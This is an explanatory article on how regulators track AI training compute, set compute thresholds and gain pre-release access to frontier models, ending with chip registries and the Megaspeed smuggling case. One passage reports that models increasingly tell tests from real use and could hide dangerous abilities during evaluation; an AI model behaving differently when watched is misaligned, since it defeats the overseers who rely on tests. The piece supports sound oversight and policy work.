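# Tracking AI Training Compute and Giving Regulators Access to Frontier Models Before Release

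## What regulators are trying to see

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer questions in mathematics and science, and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. Governments that want to oversee the few companies able to build these models need to know who is training one and what it will be able to do, preferably before the public gets it. They have two broad ways to find out. Compute tracking follows the chips and calculations used to train a model. Pre-deployment access lets government staff or outside testers try the model before its release.

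Regulators can see very little of AI development from outside. A company can train a model in a rented building, keep it on its own servers and use it there without telling anyone. Until late 2023, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the developer announced it publicly, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, found that policymakers still knew little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least of all about models that companies use only in-house.

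Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why waiting to regulate AI models until their release, as governments do with most goods, would be too late to prevent the worst harms. First, a single copy of a finished model runs on comparatively few chips, so nobody can reliably find all the copies, especially once the developer has published the model or someone has stolen it. Second, some harms would reach beyond the place where the model is running. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the design can spread without the model, and a model that is good at breaking into computers could do damage from inside the company that made it, even if it is never released.

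### What shows at each stage of a model's life

A developer first needs chips. Frontier models train on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations at once and sit in data centres by the tens of thousands. Such a data centre needs permits, a large power supply and up to several billion dollars. It usually shows up in satellite images, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site. This is the most visible stage, and private researchers already track it. The best-documented case in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that studies AI trends, is OpenAI, whose computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed such figures over time. Although Google DeepMind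 is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, the estimate for it at the end of 2025 ranges widely, from about 1 million to 2.5 million chips (counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip).

Knowing who owns AI chips also doesn't reveal who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from compute providers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that offer large numbers of AI chips, usually through the cloud. Many AI chips have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A regulator that knew where every data centre was would therefore still not know who was using each one or what for.

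Training comes next. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a program adjusts the model whenever it predicts badly. This produces a set of model weights. A US executive order on AI defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model.

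From outside, a data centre training a frontier model can be seen to draw a lot of power, but so can data centres doing many other kinds of work. Even within a frontier company, the runs that produce named models account for a small share of compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share of research and development compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These figures cover only three companies and measure spending rather than calculations, but they suggest that a regulator who sees a busy cluster should not assume it is about to produce a frontier model.

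Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. This takes much less computing than pre-training and leaves little evidence that outsiders can see. This blind spot matters because the *International AI Safety Report* found that capability gains were coming increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from bigger models alone. The report also describes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

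Outsiders see least during internal deployment, when a company uses its own model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that users report on a released model, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. None of this happens while a model is used only inside the company. An internal model may also have fewer restrictions than the public version. Companies often keep a "helpful-only" version for research that complies with any request, and staff can let an internal model read the company's code, change experimental code or start new training runs. Kwon and Casper compare internal deployment with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

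The company decides how long this stage lasts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all seem to have been used internally before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), and a company may keep a model in-house for its entire life. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on such models.

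A model becomes visible to regulators when it is released, which is too late for some purposes. A developer that offers the model only through its own servers can still change or withdraw it, but once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and others can strip out the safeguards.

### Why regulators reach for compute

Compute loosely means computing power, but training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of the Nvidia H800, can do a million billion operations per second. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would take just under four months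 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold above which some laws attach duties to models.

Regulators care about training compute because it has been a fair guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Companies paid for this growth because models get better at their basic task, such as predicting the next word, as training compute increases. The improvement follows a smooth curve that researchers can plot in advance, but they can't use the curve to tell when a particular skill will appear, which can happen quite suddenly. Compute is therefore a rough proxy for capability, and a regulator who relies on it is hoping that the imprecision won't matter much for the models trained with the most compute.

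On the practical side, Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to govern than anything else used to build a model.

Compute is detectable because it requires large buildings and a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. It is also quantifiable, since anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023. Ownership of compute, at least, has become more concentrated since. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of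 the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Data and algorithms are harder to regulate than compute. Once a training method or dataset is public, it can spread at almost no cost, whatever happens to the original. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. By contrast, two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at once. Sastry and colleagues also consider skilled people, another scarce input, but talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track or direct it. Compute is the only input that they rate "high" on all four properties, while they rate the finished model "low" on detectability.

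These ratings could become outdated, because detectability depends on training staying in a few large places. Sastry and colleagues warned that it would weaken if developers learned to spread a run across many data centres. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, such techniques and distillation had already made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. The report seems to be referring to smaller developers, though, and it still describes frontier pre-training as using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, still bases the case for governing compute on detectability, excludability and quantifiability.

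### From reporting to refusal

What a government does with all this depends on its legal powers, which form a kind of ladder.

Reporting is the lightest form of oversight. The developer must tell the authorities certain things, and the authorities mostly have to take its word. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper point out that the state does not get the underlying test data and cannot independently check the summaries.

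Registration puts the developer or the model on an official record, but does not itself permit or forbid anything. It helps because a regulator cannot follow up on a missing report from a company it doesn't know exists. Unlike SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, requires registration. New York should therefore at least know which developers the law covers, though it will still not know what models they run internally.

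Access for testing goes further because it lets officials or outside experts examine a model themselves. How much they learn depends on whether they get the public version, a safeguards-off version (one with its refusals and filters reduced or removed) or the weights. A US federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, data and weights. But Kwon and Casper observe that regulators would already have to know which company to ask, and would have no reason to ask about a purely internal model. They call the problem circular because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". The stronger powers therefore depend partly on the lighter ones.

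The strongest power a regulator could have is to delay or forbid a model. Its fullest form is a licence, without which nobody may train, use or release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models, and that governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on joining. Supporters argue that the burden would be bearable because few companies can do frontier runs, each does one or two a year, and compliance would cost little compared with the run. Critics, whose objections Sastry and colleagues record, answer that licensing would shut out competitors, centralise power and encourage the largest companies to capture their regulator. Having so few companies to regulate makes licensing look manageable, but it also makes the worry about capture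 plausible.

A government can also make a developer suspend access to a model without a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, although the administration's own review scheme was voluntary.

### What chips reveal and what models reveal

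Compute tracking can reveal an unknown developer before its model exists, partly from evidence the developer does not control, such as power use, building permits or a compute provider's records. It cannot show what the model does. Two models trained with equal compute can differ a great deal if one team has better algorithms. A specialised model, such as one for biology, can be dangerous at a small fraction of frontier compute. Stealing a model requires no new training run, and distilling a model may require only a small run.

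Testing a model measures its capabilities much more directly. A tester can ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and see whether it succeeds. But testers see only the version that the developer gives them at the time. They learn nothing about a stronger model still in training, whereas records of chip use might at least prompt someone to ask about one. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model turns out to be in practice. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden during testing. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown it can break into networks, while one that fails may have abilities the testers did not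 manage to draw out.

### Reporting, revocation and review in the United States

The United States has used several of these tools in three years. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their training of powerful models, their protection of the weights, their safety test results and any large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The following month xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed the order's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reporting duties returned when the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and California and New York passed their laws later that year. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes Washington's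 change of mind to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order sets up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by September. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

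## Measuring training compute and setting a threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. Applying a threshold requires an estimate of how many operations a training run has used or will use. Developers base this estimate on either the design of the model or the chips that train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, allow either method.

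### Two ways to estimate a run

An estimate from the model's design uses this formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (for most purposes, the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

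The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these models, the estimate has to use the number of parameters active on each token, because the full parameter count gives far too high an answer.

An estimate from the hardware needs no knowledge of the model:

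C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so U is well below 1. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that speed gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days.

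The cost depends on the rental price. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assumed $1.80 per H100-hour, which they called optimistic. At that 2024 price the run costs about $125 million, and every extra ten cents per hour adds $7 million. Their own figure for 10²⁶ is $70 million, which implies that each chip does nearly twice as much useful work as in the example above. Neither figure includes staff or the experiments before the final run.

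The EU requires a developer's estimate of training compute to be accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. When a developer publishes too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, and for models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators mostly depend on the developer's own figure, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that none of the jurisdictions it reviewed had an independent technical means of checking it.

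### Where the lines are

The EU has two compute thresholds, and neither determines a model's status by itself. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, is part of the Commission's indicative test for a "general-purpose" model, which must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly that much compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or play chess, and an unusually capable model can count even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

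The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but not by promising good safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk.

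In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a general training threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It set a separate threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The 2026 federal review scheme uses a classified threshold for cyber capability instead of a compute threshold.

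Proposals for international agreements span a much wider range. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which give numbers, and separates the level at which licensing or monitoring starts from the level at which training becomes illegal. The table lists these levels beside the legal thresholds, using the chip speed and rental price from the example above.

| Training compute | Rental cost | Time on 10,000 chips | Who draws a line here |
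|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | $12,500 | 42 minutes | Scher proposal: licensing or monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | $125,000 | 7 hours | EU: general-purpose model; Order 14110: biological models (revoked) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.25 million | 3 days | Scher proposal: ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $12.5 million | 29 days | EU: systemic risk; Miotti and Aguirre proposals: licensing or monitoring; Al Ramiah proposal: ban |
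| 10²⁶ FLOP | $125 million | 9½ months | California; New York; Order 14110 (revoked) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.25 billion | 8 years | Miotti and Aguirre proposals: ban |

Three of the proposals also limit the speed of computing clusters. Scher's would regulate clusters of 16 or more H100s. Miotti's would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s, and ban those above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Aguirre's would set both thresholds ten times higher. The numbers mean little without the duties attached to them, since Al Ramiah's proposal would forbid what the EU treats as a reason to ask questions.

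### What goes into the total

The Commission expects developers, as a general rule, to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10²⁵ threshold. This includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces), unless the synthetic data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it builds a model by merging other models' weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

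The guidelines have no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Updating the model certainly counts toward training compute, because anything that directly changes the parameters does. Generating the attempts probably counts too, as private synthetic data, including attempts the developer discards. Training a separate reward model to score the attempts does not count.

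Developers may also leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and research that helped only by teaching their staff something. A more consequential exemption covers distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs. The smaller model's developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model, but must count the compute used to produce those outputs if they stay private.

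A company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than was used to train many large models. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it so often that re-measuring every version would be a burden. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre that Heim co-wrote, recommended counting everything that directly updates the released model's parameters,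 with specified exceptions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had appeared in between, so the 1% figure, a fair reason to ignore post-training in 2024, is now a poor one. The study acknowledges that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and that among companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared much about how it trained them.

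### How many models are over each line

Published counts are outside estimates of publicly known models, so they miss any model a company keeps private. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out. It had no compute estimate for several of the 33 and included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models probably above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

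Far fewer models had reached 10²⁶. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. In both forecasts the number of models rises faster each year, though the pace differs.

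A fixed compute threshold falls further behind the frontier as training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold set exactly at the frontier would be a factor of ten below it within a year and a half.

The Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold is still 10²⁵ floating-point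 operations in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as amended to 27 July 2026.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the fullest case against these thresholds. At the time, Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, a model developer that condensed the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Cohere had an interest in the question, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

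Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. Small models were regularly beating large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Much of this progress came from better data, better training methods, and techniques that add almost nothing to training compute, such as letting a model search documents or reason step by step.

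Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B differ less in compute than in parameters, because developers train small models on far more text than the formula for a good large model would suggest. Llama-3 8B used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, used about 4 × 10²⁴. Llama-3 8B is the better model but used roughly a fifth of the compute, which is still a problem for using compute as a measure of capability.

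Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, so no particular threshold has a scientific justification, and that neither the White House nor the EU offered one. For example, the biological model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American threshold for such models sixfold without seeming to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Under any compute threshold, two models with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

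Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They argue that compute predicts a model's error on its training task, that lower error tends to bring more capability, and that more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, so they too call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But they disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is for. They think it should serve only as a first filter to identify models that need closer evaluation, and that the safeguards required of the developer should depend on that evaluation.

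A measure used for initial screening has to be cheap and available early. Developers plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, but they can test capabilities only once a model exists. Compute is also hard to game, since a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a worse model. Other regulators use simple thresholds in a similar way. US environmental assessments start with a check of whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify very large platforms.

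Hooker's own remedy keeps compute as one part of an index, so much of the apparent disagreement disappears, leaving the question of errors. Later tests can release a harmless model that the filter catches, with some wasted effort, but there may be no later test for a dangerous model that it misses. The reply therefore works well against the complaint that compute flags too many models, but much less well against the complaint that it overlooks some. Heim and Koessler assumed that models below the threshold were very unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

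### What has happened since

Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker about the proxy. They are less damaging to the filter, depending on where the line is.

During the GPT-4 period, the frontier language models were consistently the ones with the most training compute, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* observes. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run known to Epoch AI. Yet it scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0. Grok 4's uncertainty range is 144.6 to just under 150, so the true gap may be small. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as the smaller model, and the extra compute evidently did not give xAI a lead. One suspected reason is that the other companies had used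 more of their compute for experiments to find better training methods. The EU rules mostly exclude such exploratory work from the training compute total.

Training compute can be a poor way to rank models and still work as a filter for catching them. By Epoch AI's estimates, the EU threshold of 10²⁵ would have caught at least one model from every leading American developer in mid-2025. The American threshold of 10²⁶ looks much riskier because it might have caught no OpenAI models. The highest figure for an OpenAI model in Epoch's list is 6.4 × 10²⁵, for GPT-4.5, though the list has no figure for the reasoning model o3. Even the EU threshold probably missed OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini.

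Running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has also become much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost was falling about 13-fold a year. That cost depends on chip prices and model size as well as on training methods, so it does not show directly how fast a training threshold becomes outdated. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two years. At 13-fold a year, the same drop would take less than eleven months.

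So a regulator can't rely on a fixed compute threshold to mark a fixed level of danger. Heim and Koessler anticipated that lowering the threshold to keep track of a given ability would bring in more and more small companies and academics, while raising it to keep the list manageable would leave that ability unmonitored. Erben and colleagues recommend keeping the list short, using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. This is probably the most that a compute threshold can do well. However, a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after it drops out of that group, so other rules would have to cover it.

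Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, is a more direct way to stay below the threshold. The small model inherits much of the large one's ability, but the EU total leaves out the compute that produced that ability. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the developer may still not escape regulation, because the Commission can also classify a model by its benchmark results. But someone would first have to notice the model, and the compute threshold was meant to identify such models in the first place.

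Compute used to run a model causes a different problem because it is not counted in the training total. A model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason for longer before replying. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one go, and perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can work at length. These figures are illustrative, but none of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares covers this kind of compute. Heim and Koessler knew that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They expected such gains to stay limited and suggested a safety margin of about tenfold.

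*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from extra thinking tend to level off, and that a GPT-4-level model might make little use of 100,000 times more compute. But researchers can delay this plateau, and the paper reproduces a result in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

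Counting this compute toward the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer could not know before training whether the model would exceed it.

### Measuring something else

Capability tests work better as a second stage after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. They would catch a distilled model or one that uses a lot of compute to answer, but Heim and Koessler identify several drawbacks. Reassuring results are weak evidence, good tests take a great deal of effort, small changes in wording can change the results, and a developer could choose flattering tests. The main drawback is that the results come after training has started, which is too late for deciding how well to protect the weights during the run.

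Another candidate is "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better training methods by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no agreed way to measure it and publishing the figure could reveal a company's trade secrets. Regulators could also count users to find the most widely used models, but there is no user count until a model is released. The AI Act lists 10,000 registered business users as one sign of a high impact on the market.

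Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance to a percentile of the models released each year, so that it doesn't become outdated as a fixed number does. But developers would have less legal certainty, because whether a model exceeded the threshold would depend on what their rivals had trained, and not all rivals publish their compute figures.

A regulator could also apply its rules to companies rather than individual models. The small reasoning models that may have fallen below 10²⁵ operations came from OpenAI, which had other models well above it, so in practice a threshold that misses a model often still covers its developer. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million, including affiliates.

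Revenue is easy to check but is a poor indicator of whether a company develops frontier AI. A well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it sells anything, while a supermarket chain would exceed any revenue threshold. Spending on AI research and computing would be a better guide. It would include the experiments, internal models and distillation that per-model counts leave out, and these account for most of what frontier developers spend on research compute. The large companies would have trouble staying below any plausible threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

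*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) nevertheless finds generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in the current landscape, and concludes that training compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as a cheap initial screen. A company-level threshold treats a developer's harmless models like its dangerous ones unless another criterion distinguishes them, and a regulator would need rules to stop companies from moving their spending into affiliates or partnerships. It would also miss a small company that cheaply distils a frontier model, and a thief who copies the weights.

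## Locating AI chips and data centres

To find a developer that hasn't reported its training compute, a regulator can start by working out who bought large numbers of AI chips and where those chips are now.

### Sales records and a chip registry

Nvidia designs most of the chips in question, but its sales records are of limited use for locating them. It sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, and rarely deals directly with the companies that run them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that individual chips become much harder to trace once a server maker has built them into complete systems. Nvidia therefore has a good idea of how many chips exist and who first bought them, but knows much less about where they are. In December 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told two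 committees of the US House of Representatives that the chips have no inherent tracking mechanism. He compared them to laptops and Toyotas, whose makers don't know where their products end up either, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026).

An international registry of AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues list among their proposals, would try to fill this gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes one as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide, together with a chain of custody for chips and checks on their location after sale. In a simple version, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer. Anyone who later sold or scrapped the chip would have to report it, and a new owner would have to confirm the transfer.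 The regulator could then add up each company's holdings and question any company with enough chips for a frontier training run. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small amounts of compute from any such scheme, which would spare most buyers the paperwork.

Governments have tried parts of a chip registry. In March 2025, Malaysia was reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips through the country under pressure from Washington (Lim, 2025). A full registry would still miss chips sold before it opened, unless their owners declared them, and it would include any false reports people filed. Because it would record ownership, it also wouldn't show who was using the chips or what for.

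### Inspections

Inspectors can compare the registry with the chips themselves, and they don't need to count every one. Suppose a share *f* of a company's registered chips is missing, and inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random from the registry. The chance that they discover the problem is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 30 checks will reveal it about 96% of the time. If only one in a hundred is missing, inspectors need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

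Inspections work only if the inspectors choose the chips and can recognise a fake. According to Tom's Hardware, US authorities have uncovered smuggling schemes in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was accused of setting up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before shipping the chips onward. In an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, federal prosecutors allege a cruder method, in which the inspectors saw replica servers (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*). Checking the serial number on a label would not expose a good replica, so an inspector would have to switch the machine on and have the chip authenticate itself.

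### Power, permits and satellite images

A data centre is much harder to fake than a server. Its owner needs planning permission, a grid connection and often a permit for backup generators, and the applications can reveal the size of a site long before it opens. Satellite images then show how much of it has been built. The cooling equipment is especially useful because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Analysts count the fans and chillers, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside draw. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them.

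Epoch AI uses this method, together with permits and company statements, for its public database of frontier data centres. When the database opened in November 2025, it covered some of the largest American sites, which together had about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Estimates of a site's power based on cooling equipment alone can be as low as half or as high as double the true figure. Permits can narrow this range, but to estimate computing power the analyst must still guess which chips are inside, because newer chips do far more calculations per watt.

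This is a cheap way for a regulator to find the biggest sites and predict when they will open. It is much less useful for small sites, and it can't identify the tenants of a shared building. It also can't find unplugged chips, which use no power, need no cooling and fit in an ordinary warehouse.

If trade records show that a company has imported far more chips than its data centres can hold, it must be keeping the rest elsewhere. US officials noticed such a mismatch at Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore.

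### The Megaspeed affair

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A company allowed to install such chips in Malaysia can still break US law by sending them on to China. Megaspeed, which grew out of a Chinese gaming company, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within a few years. It had no revenue when Nvidia took it on in 2023, but Teter testified that a review beforehand had found no "red flags".

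From its launch in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips. These figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which Bloomberg analysed and MEXC summarised. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 190 megawatts to run. More than half of them, at least 68,000, were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of these when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the warehouses held enough chips to make up the difference.

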